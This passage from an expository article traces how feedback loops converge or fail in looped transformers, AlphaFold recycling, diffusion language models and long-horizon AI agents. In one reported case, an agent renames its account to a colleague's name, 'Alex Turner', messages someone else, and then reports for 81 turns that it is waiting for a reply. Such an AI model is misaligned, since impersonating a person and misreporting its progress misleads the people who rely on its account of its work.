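An accurate energy therefore does not guarantee convergence. Suppose the density is a single number, x, and the network adds an error of 0.001·sin(1000x) to the energy. The energy changes by at most 0.001, but the potential can change by 1 and its slope by 1,000. Such an error could stop the calculation from converging or create false fixed points, and a test that compares only energies would hardly detect it. Damping might help the calculation converge, but it could not remove the false fixed points. Developers can look for this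 problem by running complete self-consistent calculations and checking the final densities as well as the energies.

### Looped transformers during training

A looped transformer reuses one block of layers, so extra loops add computation without adding weights. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), cites a comparison between a 12-layer block run twice and a network with 24 separate layers. With the same amount of training data, the looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

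Looped models can become unstable during training. In *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer block with different numbers of loops. With 12 loops, the training error stopped falling early and stayed high, the numbers in the model's internal state kept growing, and the training updates fluctuated strongly. The researchers suspect that small amplifications accumulate over the repeated passes, both in the state and in the calculation of the updates.

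In the redesigned model, every layer can use the previous loop's result, but only to choose how to average information from the current loop. The model does not add the old state directly to the new one, so a large old state cannot simply make the new one larger. It trained stably with 12 loops.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, limit how much of the old state the model keeps. They write each pass as

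new state = A·(old state) + B·(input) + R(old state, input)

where A and B are matrices and R contains the nonlinear layers. Some earlier models simply added the input to the old state, which makes A the identity matrix, with a spectral radius of exactly 1. Others learned A without any restriction. In the experiments of Prairie and colleagues, the training runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while those that converged had stayed below 1.

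Parcae, their model, makes A diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier. The multiplier is exp(−Δ·exp(a)), where Δ is a positive step size and training sets both Δ and a. It lies between 0 and 1 for any value of a. The unrestricted model trained successfully only at the lowest of five learning rates, which set the size of the weight updates. With normalisation added to the state, it trained successfully at the two lowest. Parcae trained successfully at all five, the highest of which was five times the lowest. The researchers also had to normalise the input to prevent sudden jumps in the error late in training.

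The restriction covers only the linear part of the loop. Buehlmaier studied a small variant of Parcae and proved that the restriction keeps the model's state bounded and guarantees that a fixed point exists, but the state need not reach it. In tests with random weights, Buehlmaier varied the *carry*, the fraction of the old state that the model keeps on each pass. With a carry of 0.95, two of ten networks had not settled after 20,000 passes.

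The networks that do settle also settle more slowly when the carry is high, because the spectral radius of the whole loop cannot be lower than the carry in this design. The spectral radius averaged 0.84 in the networks with a carry of 0.3 and 0.988 in those with a carry of 0.95. At those rates, a small error eventually halves about every 4 passes in the first case and every 57 in the second.

### Stopping when the state settles

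The model in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* stops when it converges, so it can run more passes on harder problems. Inside the block, the model multiplies the state by a factor below 1 before adding each layer's output. Between passes, it multiplies the state by another such factor, α, and adds the input again. With suitable weights on the added terms, this *residual scaling* keeps the state bounded.

If the block has a gain of λ, the whole loop has a gain of at most αλ. For example, if the block has a gain of 3 and α is 0.3, the loop has a gain of at most 0.9, so it is a contraction. Movahedi and colleagues start training with a small α but let training change it, because too strong a contraction limits what the model can compute. As a result, the trained model is not guaranteed to converge, and its state oscillated on some inputs.

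The model uses adaptive damping. After each pass, it compares the current state z with f(z), the result of an undamped pass. If the difference fails to shrink for several passes, the model reduces the step size η. It stops iterating when the difference is small enough. The comparison uses the undamped result because a small η would make the damped step small even when z is far from a fixed point.

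The model has 7 million weights and solved 94.2% of a set of very hard sudoku puzzles, compared with 74.7% for TRM, a similar looped model. The researchers also trained the model to track the combined effect of a series of rearrangements, using sequences of 32, and then tested it on sequences of 128. It used more passes on the longer sequences and got about 98% right. These are all puzzles with definite rules, and the researchers did not test the model on ordinary language.

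### Running a trained model for more loops

A model that trained without trouble can still fail when run for more loops than in training. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four trained language models for 128 loops. In Parcae, Huginn and a version of Llama converted to use loops, the state settled quickly. Each layer in the looped block approached its own fixed point, so the state followed the same path on every loop. The state of the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

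One likely reason is that Ouro does not receive the original input again on each loop. Blayney and colleagues tested randomly initialised designs and found that none was stable without this repeated input. Most were stable with it, but not those that used Ouro's type of normalisation.

Blayney and colleagues also measured the spectral radius of the linear part, A, in three converted models and found values between 0.45 and 0.52, so training had not pushed it towards 1. These values do not account for the nonlinear layers and so do not describe the whole loop.

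To isolate the effect of stability, the researchers trained versions of a small Parcae model that differed only in the carry. Training used eight loops on average and never more than 16. With a carry of 0.25, the loop was stable and prediction quality stayed steady well beyond 16 loops. With a carry of 1, the state kept growing and the extra loops made predictions worse.

Preventing extra loops from doing damage does not ensure that they improve predictions. Prairie and colleagues found that Parcae's predictions improved with more loops only until roughly the average number used in training. Improvement above that average may not show that a model can go beyond its training. Le and colleagues point out that many models train with a varying number of loops, so a test has to use more loops than the largest number used in training.

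### Right answers without convergence, and convergence to wrong ones

Buehlmaier trained a small looped transformer to copy a symbol across a gap. Each position could receive information only from itself and the position before it, so the symbol moved at most one position per loop. A gap of six positions required seven loops, and Buehlmaier always trained the model with eight.

| Loops | Correct answers |
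|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 9 | 89% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 12 or more | about 7% (chance) |

The model stopped producing the answer as it approached its fixed point, although training had made that point more stable, lowering the spectral radius there from 0.84 to 0.72. The final layers had learned to extract the answer only from the state at the eighth loop, which was still changing and had a local spectral radius above 1. A newly trained final layer might still recover the answer from the fixed point, but Buehlmaier did not test this.

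Varying the number of loops between 7 and 16 during training made the model accurate over that range, though less consistently from run to run. At eight loops, one run reached 94% accuracy and another reached 66%. Accuracy still dropped when the number of loops was outside that range.

A maze-solving network can also give the right answer without ever settling at a fixed point. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, by Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, tested two networks trained only on 9 × 9 mazes: DT-Net, which repeats a block of layers, and PI-Net, a deep equilibrium model. Each network ran on 100 mazes of every size up to 99 × 99.

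DT-Net solved all the mazes when it ran for 3,000 passes. Yet in most mazes its internal state came to alternate between two values, and in some it moved between two closed loops. In mazes from 19 × 19 to 59 × 59, the state never reached a fixed point, so a program that waited for it to stop changing would have run forever. The answers could still be correct because the final layers produced the same path from each of the alternating states.

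PI-Net reached a fixed point in every maze where the researchers checked for one, up to 69 × 69, but its accuracy declined in mazes larger than 59 × 59. It sometimes converged to a wrong path, and more passes could not correct this, since its results were identical after 1,000 and 3,000 passes.

In training, the starting point of each maze was always a dead end. Both networks also lost accuracy when the start could have several exits. On 9 × 9 mazes, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. This distribution shift came from the mazes themselves, not from states that the loop produced, and extra passes did not correct the errors.

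DT-Net also made errors on mazes with circular routes, and these errors partly show what it had learned. A simple way to solve a maze is to fill in dead ends until only the solution remains, but this leaves circular routes in place. Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net with this method on 143,000 mazes that started at a dead end. The outputs matched on 98.8% of them, including many where both were wrong. DT-Net had not learned the method exactly, though, because filling dead ends also works when the start has several exits.

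The researchers then trained new networks on data that included mazes with circular routes. Even a small share of these mazes greatly improved overall accuracy, but the new networks were worse at solving mazes larger than those in training.

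## Recycling a prediction through the same network

Developers often set the number of recycling passes in advance instead of running the network until its output stops changing. AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version of the protein-structure network, makes one initial pass and then three recycles. *Using the Whole Slice* (2026) reports that this was still the default for single proteins in AlphaFold 2's public settings in 2026.

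### What AlphaFold 2 feeds back

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the protein's sequence and an *alignment*, a table of related sequences with one protein per row. Residues that tend to change together across the rows often touch in the folded protein.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes two stages in each pass through the network. First, 48 blocks of layers update two arrays of numbers, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of residues. A structure module then starts with all the residues at the same point and moves them to their predicted positions.

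The code in SymDesign's *monomer*, an adapted copy of AlphaFold 2, feeds the predicted atom positions, the processed alignment row for the protein itself, and the pair array into the next pass. All three are normally zero on the first pass. The structure module restarts from a single point on each pass, so the old positions affect the new ones only through the 48 blocks.

Every pass also receives the original sequence and alignment. If the code draws a new sample of alignment rows each time, the map changes slightly between passes, and the structure may keep moving even when it is close to a fixed point. AlphaFold 3 randomly selects up to 1,024 rows for each pass. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) explains that an alignment with 1,024 rows or fewer is used whole every time and that row order makes no difference beyond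 rounding, so sampling no longer causes variation between passes.

### Training with a random number of passes

*FastFold* (2022) describes how AlphaFold 2 makes a random number of passes, between one and four, during training. Suppose the number is three. The network runs twice with its current weights, and the second output becomes the input to the third pass. Training compares the third structure with the experimental one and calculates the weight update through the third pass only, treating the recycled input as a constant.

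Training through only the last pass saves a lot of computation. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation and the backward calculation for it takes two, then with an average of 2.5 passes, training through only the last takes 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 units per example, while training through every pass would take 7.5. It also uses less memory, because the computer stores the intermediate values of one pass instead of up to four.

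All the passes share the same weights, so training on the last pass updates the weights for all of them. With one pass, the network learns to predict a structure from scratch, and with four, it learns to improve a draft from the previous three. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, argues in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that varying the number of passes also encourages the network to find the right structure early, because any pass might be the last.

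The drafts contain the network's own mistakes, but the target is always the experimental structure, regardless of the draft's quality. Training therefore teaches the network to correct the kind of input it will receive in use, which makes recycling a simple form of training on self-generated inputs. Drafts produced very early in training may be too poor to be useful, so *RecycleNet* (2023), which adds recycling to other networks, starts training with a single pass and gradually widens the range of passes.

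When the calculation stops at the last pass, the update does not account for how an earlier pass could have produced a more useful draft for a later one. Training also does nothing to keep the loop's gain below 1, so the contraction theorem does not apply.

Developers have kept the basic method. ModelAngelo, which builds protein models from electron-microscope data, was trained with one to three recycling steps, and *Automated model building and protein identification in cryo-EM maps* reports that its performance levelled off after three. *Emyx* (2026), a network that designs new proteins, also calculates its training updates through the final pass only.

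### What extra passes change

To follow a prediction as it developed, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the network's 48 blocks. Over four passes, this gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. The network predicted both halves of LmrP, a protein of 408 residues, correctly within the first few blocks. The prediction for ORF8, a coronavirus protein with only 106 residues, changed shape several times and needed nearly all 192 steps.

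Since some proteins need the full four passes, others might benefit from more. In *Operator Learning Meets Numerical Analysis*, Zappala, Levine and colleagues (2023) ran AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for protein complexes, with 0 to 20 recycles on 29 single proteins from CASP15, a blind test of structure prediction. On average, the predictions got closer to the experimental structures with more recycles, but for some proteins they never settled. The researchers did not fix the random seeds, so some of the changes may have come from random sampling instead of the loop.

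Extra passes seem to help most on hard problems. AlphaFold 2.3 raised the maximum from 3 recycles to 20 and ends early if the structure stops changing. In *Evaluation of AlphaFold antibody–antigen modeling with implications for improving predictive accuracy*, 95% of this version's predictions used more than three recycles. *Improving peptide-protein docking with AlphaFold-Multimer using forced sampling* found that, for short protein fragments that bind to larger proteins, the first version of AlphaFold-Multimer did best with 21 recycles. Generating many predictions with random parts of the network switched off also helped, and combining this with extra recycles helped most.

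Evidence that recycling does harm is weaker. *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* tested ten recycles on small antibodies, whose three binding loops are hard to predict. Two loops got slightly better and one slightly worse, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In *Improvement of protein tertiary and quaternary structure predictions*, Adiyaman, Edmunds and colleagues (2023) fed finished models back to AlphaFold as templates. At least 20% of the models made by AlphaFold-Multimer did not improve. None of these studies established a regular oscillation like the one in the maze network DT-Net.

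A residue's predicted position can keep changing over many passes without this being an error. Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, ran AlphaFold 2 for 32 recycles on proteins with disordered regions. The residues that kept moving were those with low predicted confidence. Experiments showed that many of them also move in the real protein, so giving them a single fixed position would be misleading.

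### Short and long proteins in ESMFold

ESMFold replaces the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences. Each recycle carries over ESMFold's two internal arrays and a coarse map of the distances in the predicted structure. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that predicted structures for proteins with fewer than 100 residues settled after one recycle, while those for longer proteins kept changing. They compared each structure with the one from the previous pass, so the result doesn't show whether the structures were accurate.

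*Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that ESMFold's internal arrays hardly changed after one recycle. The cosine similarity between earlier and later values was at least 0.9998, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For lists of equal magnitude, a similarity of 0.9998 still allows a difference of about 2%, and small differences can matter more in a long chain. If a joint between two parts of a protein turns by two degrees, an atom 50 ångströms from the joint moves by about 1.7 ångströms, roughly the length of a chemical bond.

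### Stopping when the structure settles

A fixed number of passes wastes computation on easy proteins and may be too low for hard ones. In *Proteome-Scale Deployment of Protein Structure Prediction Workflows on the Summit Supercomputer* (2022), Gao, Coletti and colleagues used a stopping rule first proposed for ColabFold, a faster version of the AlphaFold software. They predicted structures for 35,634 sequences from three microbes and a plant.

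After each recycle, the program compared the predicted distances between residues with those from the previous pass. It stopped recycling if the change was below 0.5, or below 0.1 in a stricter setting. Distances suit this comparison because they stay the same when the whole protein rotates or shifts.

The program allowed up to 20 recycles, but gradually reduced this limit for proteins with more than 500 residues, to as few as six. Long proteins take much more computation, so the reduction makes sense on a busy supercomputer. It may also end some runs too early, if predictions for long proteins converge as slowly in AlphaFold as they do in ESMFold.

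### Why agreement between passes proves little

Agreement between successive AlphaFold passes is weaker evidence for a structure than agreement between laboratories that measured it independently, because each new pass uses the same weights and the same protein and starts from the previous answer. A small change between passes therefore doesn't show that the structure is right. The loop may have settled on a wrong one, much as PI-Net settled on wrong paths through mazes.

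Consistent predictions can be misleading. KaiB, a protein in the biological clock of some bacteria, switches between two folds, but AlphaFold 2 consistently predicts only one of them. Mehta altered the weights of all five AlphaFold 2 models, and none produced the other fold, which is the protein's ground state, or normal resting form.

Recycling can also make predictions less varied. *Predicting Relative Populations of Protein Conformations without a Physics Engine Using AlphaFold2* (2023) used small random samples of the alignment to make AlphaFold predict several shapes of the same protein. Doubling the number of recycles significantly increased the share of predictions in the ground state. The growing agreement was therefore partly an effect of recycling, which makes it weaker evidence that the protein has a single shape.

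AlphaFold's own confidence score is more informative than agreement between passes, but also limited. Across 10,795 protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual accuracy, so the score accounted for about 58% of the variation. A small network calculates the score from the same internal values that produce the structure, so a mistake in those values can affect both. Memorised training structures may also make the score misleading. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* attributes AlphaFold's successes with fold-switching proteins to such memorisation. Every structure in the study was in the training data of OpenFold, a close reimplementation of AlphaFold 2.

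Experimental data provide a better check. In *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, researchers used X-ray measurements of a protein crystal to rebuild each predicted structure, then gave the rebuilt model to AlphaFold as a template for the next prediction. The *free R value*, which measures the mismatch with data left out of the fitting, fell in 88 of 187 cases, and its average went from 0.33 to 0.31. The loop helped most often when the first result was poor, improving 66 of the 109 cases that started above 0.30 but only 22 of the other 78.

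### Diffusion language models and repetition

Feeding a model's estimate back into it can improve the output overall but still cause a particular fault. A *continuous diffusion language model* starts with random numbers for every position in a text and gradually removes the noise, choosing the words only at the end. In *self-conditioning*, each step also receives the previous step's estimate of the finished text. This usually improves quality because the model can refine that estimate instead of starting again.

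Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, found that self-conditioning also makes the model ELF repeat itself when it generates text without a prompt. In texts from ELF-B, one of the model's three sizes, an average of 7.28% of four-word sequences had appeared earlier in the same text. When the researchers varied only the strength of the feedback, from zero to full, repetition rose with it. A model trained without feedback hardly repeated itself.

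To explain this, they averaged the estimate over all positions in the text and studied how the average changes near a fixed point. If the other inputs stay constant, its distance from the fixed point after k steps is approximately

c₁·μ₁^k·v₁ + c₂·μ₂^k·v₂ + …

Each v is a direction, c is the starting distance along it, and μ is the gain in that direction. All the gains are below 1, so every term shrinks, but the term with the largest gain lasts longest. With gains of 0.9 and 0.5, about 35% of the first term and 0.1% of the second remain after ten steps. A constant input from the rest of the model also builds up most in the direction with the largest gain, as repeated one-step errors do.

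In ELF, the texts whose feedback pointed furthest along the dominant direction were the most repetitive. The largest measured gain stayed below 1, so the loop drew the text towards a stable but repetitive state instead of diverging. The experiment that varied the feedback is stronger evidence that feedback causes repetition than the formula is, because the formula assumes a simplified, symmetric response near the fixed point.

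The correction, *Attractor-Contrast-Escape* (ACE), needs no retraining. Zhang and colleagues generated 4,096 texts and averaged the feedback for the most repetitive quarter and for the least repetitive quarter. The difference between the two averages is the repetition direction. While the model writes, ACE subtracts a fixed amount of this direction from the feedback at every step.

ACE cut ELF-B's average repetition from 7.28% to 4.48%, while its grammar score hardly changed (80.2 to 80.6). The direction measured on ELF-B also reduced repetition in the two larger models. After the correction, 74% of ELF-B's texts were still repetitive, down from 90%. A text counted as repetitive if its repetition exceeded that of 95% of a set of BBC news articles.

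The improvement does not show up in *perplexity*, a common automatic score that measures how hard a text is for another language model to predict. Researchers usually treat lower perplexity as better, but repeated phrases are easy to predict. The most repetitive texts therefore had the lowest perplexity, and ELF-B's perplexity rose when ACE removed some of the repetition.

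## Language models and agents on long tasks

A language model's answer is a pure rollout, while a language-model agent's loop also includes the software it controls. A one-line calculation suggests that neither loop should work for long.

### The argument that success decays as p^n

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, made this case in a debate at New York University in March 2023, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model is one that continues from its own output. If such a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps in a row right with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives the length that the model completes half the time:

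p^n = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any error fails the task, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps when p is 99%, or 693 steps when p is 99.9%. When p is close to 1, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the two assumptions that the calculation needs. Every step must have the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and the model must never correct itself, so that a single error fails the task. Under these assumptions, every task is like the robot's walk along a cliff edge, the worst case for imitation learning.

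Sinha and colleagues point out that the same formula also gives reason for optimism, because gains that look small on single steps can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to the model's score on a benchmark of short questions, but the model could then complete tasks ten times as long.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. If every token is a step and p is 99.9%, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about a 0.005% chance of being right. But a poorly chosen word rarely ruins an answer, so the error rate in the formula can't be the rate of imperfect tokens.

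### Do errors lead to more errors?

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

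Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. Accuracy on single turns fell as the conversation went on, so p was not constant.

To test whether the drop in accuracy came only from the conversation getting longer, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length mattered. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, which they call the *self-conditioning effect*.

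Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns were correct, so scale had largely fixed the decline caused by length alone. They still got worse when the earlier turns contained errors. One possible reason is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of their text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. The same tendency is useful when a model learns a task from a few correct examples in its prompt.

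The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer rather than predict the most likely next word. They also suggest that earlier errors may have less influence because the software removes the reasoning from previous turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers. Deleting earlier history also reduced the effect in models that do not reason, while asking them to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

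Reasoning also increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models managed no more than six. In 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, though newer models have since replaced both. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every 10,000 steps.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) later found a similar weakness, against which reasoning gave less protection. In *Pigeonholing*, they asked models to solve a problem after a conversation in which the model appeared to have already answered it wrongly, sometimes five or more times. On 43 geometry problems, these earlier answers cut accuracy by an average of 37% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy fell for all three, even though Gemini could use up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning.

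In small open models, performance fell further as the earlier mistake was repeated. Averaged over six sets of questions, one earlier mistake lowered performance by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. After ten repetitions, at least three-quarters of the wrong answers on a set of graduate-level science questions were copies of the earlier mistake. The researchers had picked the repeated answers at random from the available choices, so the models were not just repeating an error they would have made anyway. A model's performance on a problem without the earlier mistakes poorly predicted how well it resisted their influence.

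The two results can both be right, because the tests differ. In the running-sum task, every turn requires a new total, so copying an old answer would not help and a reasoning model can ignore it. Nam and colleagues asked the same question again with an answer already in the context. Agents face both situations, because after a mistake they sometimes go on to new steps and sometimes retry the step that failed.

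Training the small models on conversations with planted mistakes made them much more resistant to such mistakes. It did not reliably help them correct their own mistakes over several live attempts, perhaps because a model can learn to ignore a bad answer without knowing a better one.

### What happens after an agent's first mistake

The second assumption, that no mistake is ever repaired, is easier to test on agents because their work leaves a complete record. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs from benchmarks in software engineering, computer use and biology. Runs averaged between 10 and 33 steps, depending on the benchmark, and the longest took 200. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Part of this collection became a public benchmark, TRAVERSE.

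After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, so the assumption that agents never recover is false, but most of these runs failed. In 38.5% of them, the agent never noticed its mistake. Agents that noticed had usually received an error message. Agents caught a mistake when nothing was visibly broken in only about one run in seven.

Mistakes also came in clusters:

| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
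|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

A mistake was thus 11 to 14 times as likely after another mistake. This is strong evidence against a constant p, but it does not show how much of the clustering the first mistake caused. Some tasks are harder than others, and mistakes cluster in the hard ones even if no mistake affects the next step. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of steps in nine tasks out of ten and on 50% of steps in the tenth, and that errors within each task are independent. Across all the tasks, a mistake follows another mistake 37% of the time and follows a correct step 4.6% of the time, a ratio of about eight. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by using doctored histories, which change the earlier errors but keep the task the same. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including web shopping.

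Feedback from the environment made a large difference to whether agents recovered from mistakes. The software agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem and a passing test confirmed the repair. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks, and they had no comparable way to check whether a repair had worked. Rahman and colleagues attributed these differences to the task and its feedback, not to the software that ran the agent.

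An outside check can also help after the runs have finished, by picking the best of several attempts at the same task. Scout, a small model trained to judge each step of a run, raised success this way from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software benchmark. Much larger general-purpose models were poor at judging steps, and the best of six found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs.

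### Mistakes get harder to repair with time

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, measured how recovery from a mistake depends on the number of steps since it was made. They collected 619 failed runs from six computer-use agents and identified the step that caused each failure. They restored the computer to its state at that step, or up to 25 steps later, and let the same agent continue.

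Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 23.7% of these states and GPT-5.5 from 21.7%, while the other four agents did worse. Claude's rate fell from 29% immediately after the mistake to 18% after 20 steps. After 25 steps, no agent recovered. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so by then they could no longer see the one that showed the mistake. The figures for the two best agents rest on few cases because those agents rarely failed. GPT-5.5 had only 27 failed runs. The recovery rates also understate how often agents recover in general, since every case came from a run in which the agent had already failed to recover once.

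Telling the agents that something had gone wrong helped a little, and telling them where helped nearly three times as much, so they had more trouble finding a mistake than recognizing that one existed. Many agents repaired only what was on the screen. When a mistake in one application had spread to another, they failed to return to the first application in 67% of attempts.

An agent often already has the information it needs to notice an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. They also used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred less than a fifth of the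 way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction.

Wang and colleagues judged that going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

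### How recovery changes the calculation

A three-state model shows how much a task's success depends on recovery from mistakes. A run is *sound* if nothing is wrong, *contaminated* if it contains a mistake the agent can still repair, and *failed* if the damage is permanent. At each step, a sound run becomes contaminated with probability 3%, about the rate at which the software agents erred after a correct step. A contaminated run fails with probability 10%, returns to sound with probability r, and otherwise stays contaminated. The task succeeds if the run is sound at the end.

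| Chance of repair per step (r) | Mistakes repaired before they become permanent | Success on a 100-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 23 steps |
| 10% | 50% | 23% | 44 steps |
| 40% | 80% | 54% | 112 steps |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 228 steps |

The first row is the p^n argument with p = 0.97. In the other rows, success on long tasks still decays exponentially, but the error rate per step is roughly 3% times the share of mistakes the agent never repairs. Raising the repaired share from 80% to 90% halves this rate and so doubles the length. Halving mistakes from 3% to 1.5% of steps would have the same effect.

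If no damage were permanent, the chance that a run is sound would level off instead of decaying towards zero. With r at 40%, it would settle at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.03), or 93%, however long the task. Errors level off in the same way in a contraction. But many agents take actions they cannot undo, such as deleting files or sending messages, so recoverability matters as much for them as it does for a robot.

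The example is optimistic in keeping r constant. For the agents Hu and colleagues tested, the chance of repair fell the longer a mistake remained, so a mistake still unrepaired after 20 steps was likely to be permanent.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

An agent's steps are hard to count because two agents can divide the same work differently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task duration at which an agent should succeed half the time. An 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

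Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its chance of completing an n-minute task is then p^n, where p is its chance of getting through one minute without failing. The 50% horizon is therefore a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise.

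People fit the pattern less well. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the data mixed people of different ability.

In February 2026 he changed his mind. A new analysis of the METR data had replaced the constant rate with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

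exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1 the rate falls during the task, and if k is above 1 it rises. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

For an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time, the two accounts predict:

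| Task length | Success with a constant rate | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% |

The two predictions differ most when reliability has to be high. If the rate is constant, the longest task that the agent completes 99% of the time is one that would take a person almost nine minutes, compared with about 31 seconds if k = 0.6.

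Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves of this kind cannot show whether the failure rate changes during a task. Each task in the METR data has only one length, so the curve compares different tasks. If half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure every hour and the other half carry a 5% risk, then 27.5% of runs fail in the first hour. By the sixth hour, nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and only 6.7% of the surviving runs fail in that hour. The failure rate appears to fall steeply, although it is constant within each task. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to his first paper.

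Zhao's proof covers the curve that METR fits, in which the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. METR (2026) uses this curve to calculate the 80% horizon as h·(1/4)^(1/β). Zhao shows that if β is below 1, constant, rising and falling rates within tasks can all produce exactly the same curve. If β is exactly 1, only constant and rising rates can. In both cases, more data of the same kind would not distinguish between the possible rates. If β is above 1, only a rising rate fits his model.

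Running the same task several times helps show how much tasks differ in difficulty for an agent. If every task of some length has a 50% chance of success, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If half the tasks always succeed and the other half always fail, both runs succeed 50% of the time. In METR's data, an agent's runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. The tasks therefore differ a great deal in how hard they are for a given agent.

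Zhao re-estimated k from these repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling rate. In METR's older dataset, the estimates for all five of the strongest models suggested a rising rate. The newer dataset gave weaker support for a rise. Zhao could check five strong models there with runs from separate batches, and the estimates for three of them suggested a rising rate. When he used only tasks that METR had timed people on, the estimates suggested a rising rate for none of ten models.

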